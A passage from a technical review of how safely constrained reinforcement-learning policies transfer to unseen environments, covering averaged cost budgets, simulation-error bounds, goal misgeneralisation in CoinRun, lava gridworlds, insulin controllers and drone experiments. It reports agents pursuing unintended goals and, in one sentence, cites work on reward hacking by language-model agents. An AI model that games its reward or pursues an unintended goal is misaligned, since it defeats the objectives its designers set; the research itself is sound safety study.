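$$\frac{9 \times 2 + 60}{10} = 7.8,$$

so the policy passes, although it exceeds the budget sixfold in the building with the ramp.

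The self-adjusting penalty $\lambda$ does not correct this, because the average cost of 7.8 is below the budget and $\lambda$ therefore falls. If driving fast on the ramp earns more reward, the policy can speed up there until the cost in that building reaches 82, which is when the average reaches the budget.

For a customer whose building has a ramp, the cost is 60 on every trip. The average cost can also exceed the budget of 10 if the mix of buildings changes. When a share $p$ of the buildings have ramps, the expected cost is $2(1-p) + 60p$, which passes 10 once $p$ is above about 14%. The fleet as a whole can therefore go over budget even if every building is familiar.

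Domain randomization has the same weakness when engineers combine it with a cost budget. The usual formulation limits the expected cost averaged over all the randomized simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average can underestimate the cost in the real system, which is one particular environment.

A separate limit for every building would remove the problem, but it can reduce return. If the robot cannot detect a ramp until it is on one, it may have to drive slowly everywhere to stay within the limit on ramps. Limiting only the average across buildings avoids that loss of return, but the people in the buildings with ramps bear the risk.

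### Small errors in a simulator accumulate

A simulator that is almost right at every step can still give a badly wrong total cost. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the standard result on this, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It compares the same policy in two environments whose transition probabilities differ slightly.

Let $P(s'|s)$ be the probability that the real system moves from state $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, and $\hat{P}(s'|s)$ the corresponding probability in the simulator. The error $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next states. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the simulator assigns at most a thousandth of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. Costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$ and are the same in both environments.

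Write $V(s)$ for the expected discounted cost from state $s$ in the real system and $\hat{V}(s)$ for the same quantity in the simulator. Each equals the immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state. The immediate costs cancel when we subtract one from the other, which leaves

$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s'|s)\left[V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\right] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P(s'|s) - \hat{P}(s'|s)\right] V(s').$$

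Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ in any state. The first sum is an average of such differences, so it is at most $\Delta$. For the second sum, note that $V$ can never exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of paying $c_{\max}$ at every step forever. Moving a probability of $\epsilon$ between states can therefore change the sum by at most $\epsilon\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Together these give

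$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\, c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 9.9, so a policy with zero cost in simulation could have a real cost that high.

The square in the denominator comes from the length of the run. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps. An error can occur at any of about 100 steps, and its consequences can last for about another 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers methods that learn a model of the environment, notes that errors in the predicted reward are less serious than errors in the transitions, because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon.

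A simple case comes close to the bound. In the simulator, the robot never fails, so its cost is 0. In the real building, at each step there is a probability of 0.001 that it falls into a permanent unsafe state, for instance by tipping over in front of a fire exit. From then on it costs 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100. The expected cost $x$ before the fall satisfies

$$x = 0.99\,(0.999\,x + 0.001 \times 100),$$

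which gives $x \approx 9.0$. A robot with a budget of 1 would pass easily in the simulator and exceed the budget ninefold in the building. At ten decisions a second it would fall, on average, after less than two minutes, yet a test of single steps would find the simulator's prediction correct 999 times in 1,000.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain the small difference between 9.9 and 9.0. The derivation above lets the simulator misplace a fresh $\epsilon$ of probability at every step, although a robot that has already fallen cannot fall again. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap between the real and the simulated distribution of states, which is still at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. With correct costs and $c_{\max} = 1$, their bound becomes

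$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

This bound exactly equals the cost in the example, and Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of two-state environments to prove that no better general bound exists. The improvement matters more for larger errors. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the older bound is 495, even though the total cost cannot exceed 100. The new bound is about 83.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and many errors do much less harm. If the robot collided with the same probability of 0.001 per step but recovered after one step, the expected cost would be about 0.1 instead of 9.0. Some errors do no harm. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television that shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the camera image badly but gives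 the correct value for every policy.

A simulator that is 99% accurate on average can still be wrong about one crucial transition. High average accuracy therefore gives little assurance that a policy trained in the simulator is safe, particularly since training tends to produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors.

Even a tiny simulator error can make a policy break a constraint if the policy uses its whole cost budget in training. An example by As and colleagues has a start state and two states that the system never leaves once it enters them. One of these gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. In every simulator, action $a_1$ leads to the costly state with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$ and action $a_2$ with probability $\frac{1}{2}$. In the real system, both probabilities are higher by $\epsilon$. The budget equals the simulated cost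 of $a_1$, so training chooses $a_1$ for its higher reward. The resulting policy breaks the constraint in the real system however small $\epsilon$ is, although $a_2$ would have satisfied it.

The violation in this example is small, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ the real cost is about 51.5 against a budget of 50.5. But the example shows that accurate simulators alone cannot guarantee safety when reward and cost rise together, because the optimisation then leaves no margin below the budget.

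### Networks memorise a limited set of environments

A network can keep its cost low in a fixed set of training buildings either by learning to respond to stairs and people wherever they appear or by learning to recognise the individual buildings. If a red fire extinguisher hangs just before a staircase in one training building, "turn left at the red extinguisher" avoids the stairs as well as a rule about stairs would. Both rules earn the same reward and the same cost in training, so training does not favour the general one. In a new building, the extinguisher may hang somewhere else, and the rule based on it may no longer avoid the stairs.

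In 2018, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues studied how agents generalise in gridworlds, which are small maps of square cells. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found perfect generalisation was possible, but with 10,000 training environments.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Karl Cobbe and colleagues, introduced CoinRun, a video game for measuring the effect. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. As in the rest of Procgen, a program generates the levels, so researchers can train on some and test on others. Given enough levels and training time, the algorithms in the paper learned a nearly optimal policy for all levels.

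Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents stay safe when they have few environments to train in. The training and test gridworlds had the same rules and came from the same distribution, differing only in their starting arrangement. Even after training in 1,000 environments, an agent using a standard algorithm still moved onto lava in some of the unseen ones. Good performance in training did not predict these failures. Hazards that came several steps after the mistake were even harder to avoid.

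Much recent work uses generated environments to prevent memorisation. For example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put the agent in a new maze in every training episode. The agent cannot succeed by remembering routes, but it can still learn the wrong behaviour from a feature that all the mazes share.

### Estimates are unconstrained where the agent has never been

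Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to estimate the return that follows each state or action, and safe methods often add another to estimate the cost. These estimates can be far too high or too low for states and actions that are not in the training data.

Because the agent picks the action with the highest rating, such errors bias it towards actions the network has overestimated. Suppose four actions are each worth 5, and the network rates them 3, 4, 6 and 7. The ratings are right on average, but the agent takes the action rated 7. Q-learning also uses that 7 to update its estimate for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier states. When the network estimates costs, the agent instead favours actions whose cost the network has underestimated.

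An agent that is still exploring can correct an overestimate of an action's value. It takes the action, receives less reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate, though taking the action may cause an accident. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data cannot test its estimates this way.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) examines this problem in a method that learns from recorded data and then has to perform new tasks without practice. In a simulated maze, the method's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, but its policies earned low returns. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward movement from the data and had the agent try to reach two goals. The original method overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while a version modified to lower the value of actions absent from the data reached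 both. These tests measured return, not cost, but a method could underestimate cost in the same way.

Once engineers freeze a policy, nothing corrects its mistakes in unfamiliar states. Some policies choose actions by comparing their estimated values, and others use a network that outputs an action directly. Both kinds rely on extrapolation to choose an action in an unfamiliar state.

One wrong action can then lead to many more, as with García and Fernández's copied helicopter controller. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.01 per step in familiar states. If it always recovers immediately, it makes an average of one wrong move in 100 steps. If the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where every later move is wrong, the average is about 37. The error rate in familiar states is the same, so testing only in those states cannot reveal the difference.

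Learned simulators have the same weakness. Dann and colleagues note that a model can match everything a policy experiences and still be wrong about states that the policy rarely or never visits. A new policy trained inside the model may visit those states. The survey of model-based methods gives a version of the simulation lemma for this case, with one error term for the model's mistakes on its data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Some researchers therefore use learned models only for short simulated runs, such as those of fewer than ten steps.

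### A policy can keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun to show an agent pursuing the wrong goal. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training, but it was placed randomly in the test levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles there, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

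The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned it equally well in training. "Go right" described the agent better, because when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The network that estimated future reward had a different error. On 950 images, it gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

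A success rate can hide this failure because the coin is often in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the behaviour, repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it.

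Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward with how well it fits a fixed rule that has no goal. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 that a policy that got stuck was doing so. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

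In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the necessary share depends on the task. They trained agents in three gridworld games, varying the share of levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal called for different behaviour. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. A game with keys and chests needed a similar share. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

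Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the failure to averaging returns across levels. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of its average return. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave such a small loss in place. Their theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it will happen in any particular training run.

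Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible return. This differs from the worst-case criterion, which can waste training on levels where even the best policy earns little. In the corner game, every regret-based method they tried worked even when only 1% of the training levels were informative. A weakness of this approach is that calculating regret requires the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, one version that estimated it from past attempts did worse than ordinary training.

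Brown and Young tested how unintended goals depend on an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, either in one stage or in two stages with different targets. They then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 new combinations. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object correctly predicted, for 89.73% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often.

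The agent also kept goals from the first stage through the second. If both targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and hardly learned the new one. For instance, an agent trained on a black cross and then a red cross would tend to pursue crosses and give little weight to red. Further training on the right goal may therefore leave part of an earlier wrong goal in place.

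It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained on a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young offer a method for predicting such preferences from the training history, but they have tested it only in their own simple mazes.

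None of these experiments included a safety cost, and the worst result was a missed reward. But a cost signal can be ambiguous in the same way. If everyone in the simulated buildings wears a reflective vest, a delivery robot can stay within its collision limit by avoiding vests. It may then drive competently towards a person who isn't wearing one.

### What more training environments can fix

Training in more environments of the same kind is the most direct way to counter memorisation. Each additional building makes it harder for the policy to succeed by recognising buildings, so training favours rules that work in all of them.

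Training in many different buildings partly corrects unreliable estimates, because new layouts take the robot into new states and give the network more data. But a good policy keeps away from the edge of the stairs in every building, so even thousands of buildings may provide little experience of how to recover there. To provide that experience, engineers would have to start some training runs in awkward positions or disturb the robot on purpose.

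A larger sample of buildings does not change an averaged constraint. If 100 of 1,000 buildings have ramps, the expected cost in the earlier example is still 7.8. But a larger sample makes the engineers more likely to notice the problem. If one building in ten has a ramp, a random sample of ten contains no ramps about 35% of the time, and the measured cost is then only 2. A sample of 100 almost certainly contains at least one ramp. The engineers still have to look at the buildings separately and change the constraint.

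Adding more environments also doesn't help with a simulator error that all of them share. A robot trained on ten thousand floor plans with the same unrealistic wheel friction learns nothing about slipping. Randomizing the friction may help if the range includes the real value. But in the example by As and colleagues, every simulator has the same small error, and the resulting policy is unsafe however the simulators are weighted.

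Extra training environments help correct a wrong goal if they separate the intended goal from its substitutes. A hundred thousand levels with the coin at the end did not teach the agent to seek the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere in the level.

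The designers of that experiment knew which feature to vary. Regret-based training can find informative levels without anyone identifying them in advance, but only if its source of levels can produce them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with no such levels, the method succeeded only if its random edits could move the cheese out of the corner or make an equivalent change.

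## Experiments that measure safety in unseen simulated environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of whether an agent stays safe when its surroundings change. The test is one of eight safety problems for reinforcement learning agents and uses a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent trains in a single grid, where a bridge offers a safe path past lava. In the test grid, the bridge has moved one cell, so an agent that repeats its training route can walk into the lava.

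Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to earn a high reward but struggled to reach the maximum return in the group of problems that includes this one. In that group the reward measures exactly what the designers want, so a badly chosen reward cannot be the cause.

Leike and colleagues describe such grids as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting. But the test is severe, because an agent that has seen only one grid has no evidence that bridges can move. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents also scored far below zero on the test before training, though training raised their scores.

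### Lava in new grids

Kenton and colleagues varied the number of grids used to train an agent. Their standard agent still stepped on lava in unseen grids after training in 1,000 others. Each grid is five cells by five and contains walls, one lava cell and one goal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on the lava, and either event ends the run. Otherwise, the run ends after 50 steps with a reward of 0.

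The agent gets one run in each test grid and does not learn from it. Kenton and colleagues measure the share of test grids in which the agent reaches the goal and the share in which it steps on the lava. They treat running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe.

As the standard algorithm in the experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network form of Q-learning. They trained it until it stopped improving on its training grids, and repeated the training with nine random seeds. In the test grids, agents that failed to reach the goal often ended in the lava rather than running out of time.

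The agent saw the whole grid in one version of the task. In another, it saw only the cells around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. Agents that saw the whole grid reached the goal more often, but they stepped on lava about as often as agents with the partial view. Missing information about the map therefore does not seem to explain most of the accidents.

One remedy was to train nine networks separately, from different random starting points, and average their estimates of each action's value. Kenton and colleagues show a grid in which moving left leads into the lava. One of the nine networks gave that move the highest value, so an agent using that network alone would have moved into the lava, but the average was highest for a different move.

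Suppose eight networks output −0.8 for the move left and the ninth outputs 0.9. The average is about −0.61, so the ninth network's error no longer determines the action. If the nine networks' errors are independent and equally large, averaging reduces their typical size to a third. But all nine networks learn from the same grids, and averaging does not reduce errors they share.

The other main remedy was a blocker, a second network that predicts whether an action will lead to a catastrophe. While the DQN trained, Kenton and colleagues stored every state and action with a label for whether a catastrophe followed. They trained the blocker on this data after the DQN had finished training. In a test grid, the blocker checks the action with the highest estimated value. If it predicts a catastrophe with confidence above a set threshold, it rejects the action and checks the next best one. If it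 rejects every action, the run ends.

Most of the remedies reduced the share of catastrophes, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker raised too many false alarms, ending some runs that would have succeeded. In a grid, ending such a run loses only the reward for the goal.

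The blocker also needs examples of catastrophes, so on a physical robot engineers would need a source other than the agent's own accidents.

### Immediate and delayed hazards

Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and cut the controls to six actions, which reduced training from 256 million steps to 10 million. The coin stayed at the right-hand end, so the confusion between "get the coin" and "go right" did not arise.

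This time, Kenton and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They combined the five agents by majority vote in one test and by averaging their action probabilities in another. Neither combination fell into the lava significantly less often than a single agent, although both did slightly better with only 10 training levels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, did worse than the single agent.

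Kenton and colleagues offer the timing of the mistake as an explanation. In the grids, the agent is on the lava one step after the wrong move. In CoinRun, the agent makes the mistake when it jumps but doesn't land in the lava until several steps later, and it cannot save itself in mid-air. To judge a jump, a network has to predict where the jump will end in a level it has never seen.

A blocker like the one used in the grids would not solve this, because it rejects only the action just before the catastrophe. By then the character is already above the lava, and no action can prevent the catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues did not report a blocker of this kind for CoinRun.

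The delivery robot faces a similar delay when it drives towards a staircase. It travels at 1.5 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres to stop. If it makes ten decisions a second, it has to start braking 15 decisions before the edge. A check that looks one decision ahead covers only 15 centimetres, which is too late. On a floor where the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 30 decisions and 2.25 metres to stop. It then has to start braking earlier than it ever did in training, even though the staircase looks the same.

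The two experiments differ in more than delay. In the grids, lava earned −1 and running out of time earned 0, so the safer failure scored higher. In CoinRun both earned −5, so apart from any effect of discounting, the agent had no reason to prefer running out of time to falling into lava. The experiments also used different algorithms and combined different numbers of networks. The results are consistent with the timing explanation, but these other differences may also have contributed.

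A further test in CoinRun supports it more directly. Kenton and colleagues asked whether the agent could predict that it was about to fall, so that it could call a person for help. Each of the five PPO agents has a network that estimates future reward. The alarm uses

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the five estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The mean matters because an agent in danger should expect little reward. The standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree, which they tend to do in unfamiliar situations.

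Kenton and colleagues ran the combined agent once in each of 1,000 test levels and measured how well $U$ distinguished the moments before a fall from other moments. For agents trained on 10 levels, using the disagreement as well as the mean predicted falls one step ahead better than using the mean alone. The benefit was smaller for predictions over ten steps and for agents trained on 25 levels. Falls were much harder to predict over ten steps than over one, whichever signal the alarm used.

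The alarm is therefore most accurate one step before the character lands in the lava, when even a person who takes over cannot save it. A warning before the jump would help, but it requires predicting further ahead. A late warning would be more useful in a car, because the driver can still brake or steer in the final second.

### Insulin controllers on new patients

The DQN and PPO agents had no cost budget. Kwon and colleagues used a simulator of people with diabetes to test eight algorithms designed to stay within one. Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin, an amount of carbohydrate, both or neither. The policy does not control the background insulin that some patients receive.

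Hazards here are also delayed, because insulin keeps acting long after the injection. A policy that reacts to a high reading with several doses in a row can push glucose too low later, a problem clinicians call insulin stacking. Kwon and colleagues account for this by calculating the reward from a forecast of the next two hours. They compare the predicted risk after the recommended action with the predicted risk if the policy does nothing.

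The simulator contains 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. They differ in weight, how fast they absorb food and how they respond to insulin. The children weigh from 23.7 to 45.5 kilograms. Each patient can have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, or type 2, in which it makes some but responds to it poorly. Type 2 patients can be simulated with or without an insulin pump.

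For each algorithm, Kwon and colleagues trained nine policies, one for each combination of age group and condition, and repeated this with three random seeds. They trained each policy for five million steps on only one patient, the first in its age group, then froze it and ran it on the other nine patients in that group.

Two clinical measures describe the results. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average over time of

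$$r = 10\left[1.509\left((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\right)\right]^2,$$

where $G$ is the glucose level. It is close to 0 at 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both limits of the range. It reaches about 22 at 50 mg/dL and again at 250 mg/dL, so falling 20 below the lower limit counts as much as rising 70 above the upper one.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
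|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28 | 76.73 | −10.55 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36 | 77.70 | −11.66 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08 | 75.42 | −12.66 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94 | 74.50 | −10.45 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29 | 75.20 | −10.09 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98 | 74.09 | −8.89 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.79 | 74.43 | −8.37 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74 | 38.75 | +2.01 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

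The algorithms enforce the budget in different ways. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, for example, use the self-adjusting penalty $\lambda$, while CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. Time in range still fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. For CPO, time outside the range rose from about 3 hours a day to about 5.6.

Kwon and colleagues give a risk index below 5 and a time in range above 80% as examples of safety limits. On average, the seven algorithms met both limits on their training patients but neither on unseen patients.

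PCPO is the exception only because it had already failed in training, where it kept glucose in range 37% of the time. It improved slightly on unseen patients, which illustrates Kirk and colleagues' warning that a policy that does badly everywhere has no gap between training and test performance.

Without a shield, the seven algorithms that had trained successfully produced more low-glucose events than high-glucose events in unseen patients, for every condition. Low glucose is the more dangerous of the two, and it was more common even though the cost function penalises it more heavily. In patients with type 1 diabetes, CPO's event rates were 12.43% for low glucose and 0.34% for high glucose.

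It also happened despite the simulator's safeguards. The simulator blocks insulin doses when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour between doses and allows at most eight a day. These rules prevent some obvious mistakes, but a dose given at a reading of 100 mg/dL can still be too large for the patient.

### How much of the gap comes from the new patients

A loss of ten points could have causes other than the change of patient, such as the length of the test. The policies trained on one-day runs, but Kwon and colleagues evaluated them on seven-day runs. If they had scored the training patients over one day and the unseen patients over seven, small errors that build up over a week would have widened the gap.

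An appendix to their paper indicates that this did not happen, because it gives seven days as the test length for training patients too. That figure appears with a plot of reward against time in range and is not repeated in the main comparison. If it also applies to the main comparison, the longer test affects both columns of the table and cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

The test patients may also be harder to treat. No policy in the experiment was trained on them, so we don't know how well such a policy would do. If, for example, policies trained on the test patients kept them in range 82% of the time, about half of CPO's loss would come from the patients being harder to treat, and half from using a policy on patients it had not trained on.

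With a shield checking its actions, CPO kept people with type 2 diabetes and a pump in range about 95% of the time. Good control of these patients was therefore possible, so harder patients cannot fully explain this group's results without a shield. The evidence is weaker for the other groups, where CPO with a shield reached about 86% and 80%.

The size of the loss also varies between tables in the same paper. Without a shield, CPO averages 76.73% on unseen patients in the main comparison, but about 80% when the separate results for each condition are averaged with equal weight. Averaged this way, the seven algorithms lose between about 5 and 12 points, which is less than in the main comparison for most of them.

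The table is less useful for ranking the algorithms, because the standard deviation between seeds is as high as 6 points, which is more than most of the differences between algorithms. The seven losses are also not independent confirmations, because every algorithm was trained and tested on the same patients in the same simulator.

The most important limitation of the result is that the policy was trained on a single patient. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on individual patients are scarce, and because it prevents a policy from memorising many patients' characteristics. But a policy trained on one patient cannot learn how patients differ, just as an agent trained on one grid cannot learn that bridges move. The experiment shows that meeting a cost budget on one patient is poor evidence that a policy will be safe for the next. It does not estimate how much safety would differ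 between training and unseen patients for a policy trained on fifty patients, although a developer with this kind of simulator could easily train one.

### A drone that responds more slowly than in training

In the diabetes experiment, many properties of the patient change at once. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) systematically varies one part of the environment. Its example is a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors that moves sideways by tilting. The policy receives the drone's position and velocity and commands a tilt angle.

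In the training simulator, the drone reaches the commanded angle instantly. The full simulator also models the rotation of the drone's body, so a separate controller needs time to turn the drone towards that angle. Engineers often simplify training simulators this way to speed up learning.

The drone has to fly to a point 9 metres away horizontally and 9 metres up without ever going beyond that horizontal distance. The goal is on the edge of the safe region, so any horizontal overshoot is a violation. Rabiei and colleagues trained the policy with PPO-Lagrangian (called PPO-Lag in the diabetes study), then ran it in the full simulator without further training.

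The researchers varied two properties of the tilt controller. Its natural frequency, from 2 to 12 radians per second, determines how fast it responds. Its damping ratio, from 0.2 to 1.0, determines how far the drone swings past the commanded angle before settling. For each combination, they ran the same policy from 100 starting conditions and counted the runs that left the safe region.

Violations occurred only when the frequency was at most 5 and the damping ratio was at most 0.6. Every other combination had none in 100 runs. The policy was the same throughout, so the differences in safety came from a component missing from its training. The tilt was also furthest from the commanded angle where the violations occurred.

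Rabiei and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss of safety. Let $\delta$ be the largest probability of leaving the safe region that training allows, and let $e_0$ be the expected tilt error at the start. Each step, the controller leaves at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous error, and each change in the command adds at most $\beta$ times the size of the change. $D$ is a limit on the total expected change in the commands over the run, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity. The probability of staying safe for the whole run is then at least

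$$1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The argument has three steps.

1. The two simulators would move the drone identically if its tilt always matched the command, so at each step their probabilities differ by at most $L$ times the expected tilt error.
2. Every tilt error dies away geometrically. An error of size $e$ contributes at most $e + \alpha e + \alpha^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\alpha)$ over the run. Adding up the initial error and those caused by changing commands gives $(e_0 + \beta D)/(1-\alpha)$.
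3. The sum of the differences at each step limits how far the probability of any event can differ between the simulators, including the event that the drone stays in the safe region throughout.

For example, if $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$, $D = 1$ and there is no initial error, a drone with a quick controller ($\alpha = 0.5$) stays safe with a probability of at least 92.5%. With a slow controller ($\alpha = 0.9$), the bound drops to 72.5%. Training with a smaller $\delta$ raises the bound, but even $\delta = 0$ guarantees only 75% for the slow controller.

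The experiment agrees with the direction of the bound but does not test its size. The bound requires some randomness in the drone's motion, so that a slightly different tilt changes the probabilities of the next position only slightly, but the equations for the simulated quadrotor contain no such noise. Rabiei and colleagues also note that they could not separate the effect of changing commands from the effect of the controller, because the policy reacts to the drone's motion and so issues different commands with each controller.

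Finding no violations in 100 runs at a single combination of settings also doesn't show that the policy meets its 2.5% tolerance. If the true probability of a violation were 3%, 100 independent runs would contain none about 5% of the time.

Rabiei and colleagues report violations and tilt errors but not the return in the full simulator. Their earlier work examined the loss of reward after the same kind of transfer. Because safety and reward were measured in separate experiments, a reader cannot tell whether the controllers that kept the drone safe also let it reach the goal quickly. The grid and CoinRun experiments do better because they report both the share of levels solved and the share that ended in lava.

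### What these experiments have in common

In the grid, CoinRun, diabetes and drone experiments, researchers froze a policy and directly measured unsafe outcomes in environments it had not trained in. The surveys of safe exploration lack this evidence.

The changes in these experiments cover only some of the ways a new environment can differ. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides such changes into five types, by whether they affect the starting state, the transition probabilities, the reward, the observations or the way the policy itself runs. It illustrates them in a grid with obstacles. Changing the starting state puts the agent on a different side of the grid, and changing the transitions makes the obstacles move. Changing the observations shifts everything the agent sees by one cell but leaves the grid as it was.

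By this classification, the 2019 experiments with lava changed only the starting state, since the rules and hazards were the same in every level. The diabetes and drone experiments changed the transitions. None of the experiments changed how the sensors represent the world, as happens when a laser passes through a glass door. In all of them, the policy could have encountered the hazard during training, such as lava, low glucose or the edge of the safe region, so they provide no failure rates for new kinds of hazards.

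Kenton and colleagues varied the number of training environments without using a cost budget, while Kwon and colleagues used cost budgets but trained each policy on only one patient. Neither experiment shows how many patients or buildings a policy needs to train on to stay within its cost budget in a new one. To find out, researchers could train the same constrained algorithms on one, three, ten and thirty patients and test them all on a separate group.

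Tests of this size are too small to rule out rare accidents. Even 1,000 independent runs without an accident would be compatible with a true accident rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet of delivery robots that makes 1,000 trips a day would have about three accidents a day.

The unseen environment in each experiment is also a simulation, built on its designers' assumptions. The diabetes simulator, for example, uses the same equations for the effect of exercise on glucose in all 30 patients. The measured gap does not include any error in those equations, because they apply to both the training and test patients.

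## Where simulators and real robots differ

Errors that all the simulated environments share appear when engineers run the policy on a physical robot. Robotics researchers study these errors as the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap.

### Why robots train in simulation

A robot that learns by trial and error in the physical world learns slowly and breaks often. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, note that every fall during learning can damage a legged robot, and that resetting it for the next attempt is hard to automate. A simulated robot resets at once and learns much faster. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, simulated a dog-sized robot roughly a thousand times faster than real time. Each training session took at most eleven hours on a personal computer.

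Simulators have since improved. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once and repeat an experiment exactly. But every simulator approximates the physical world, and they argue that the reality gap consists of many smaller gaps. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts these gaps by the part of the decision process they affect: what the robot observes, how its actions take effect, how the world responds, and what reward follows.

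### Contact and friction

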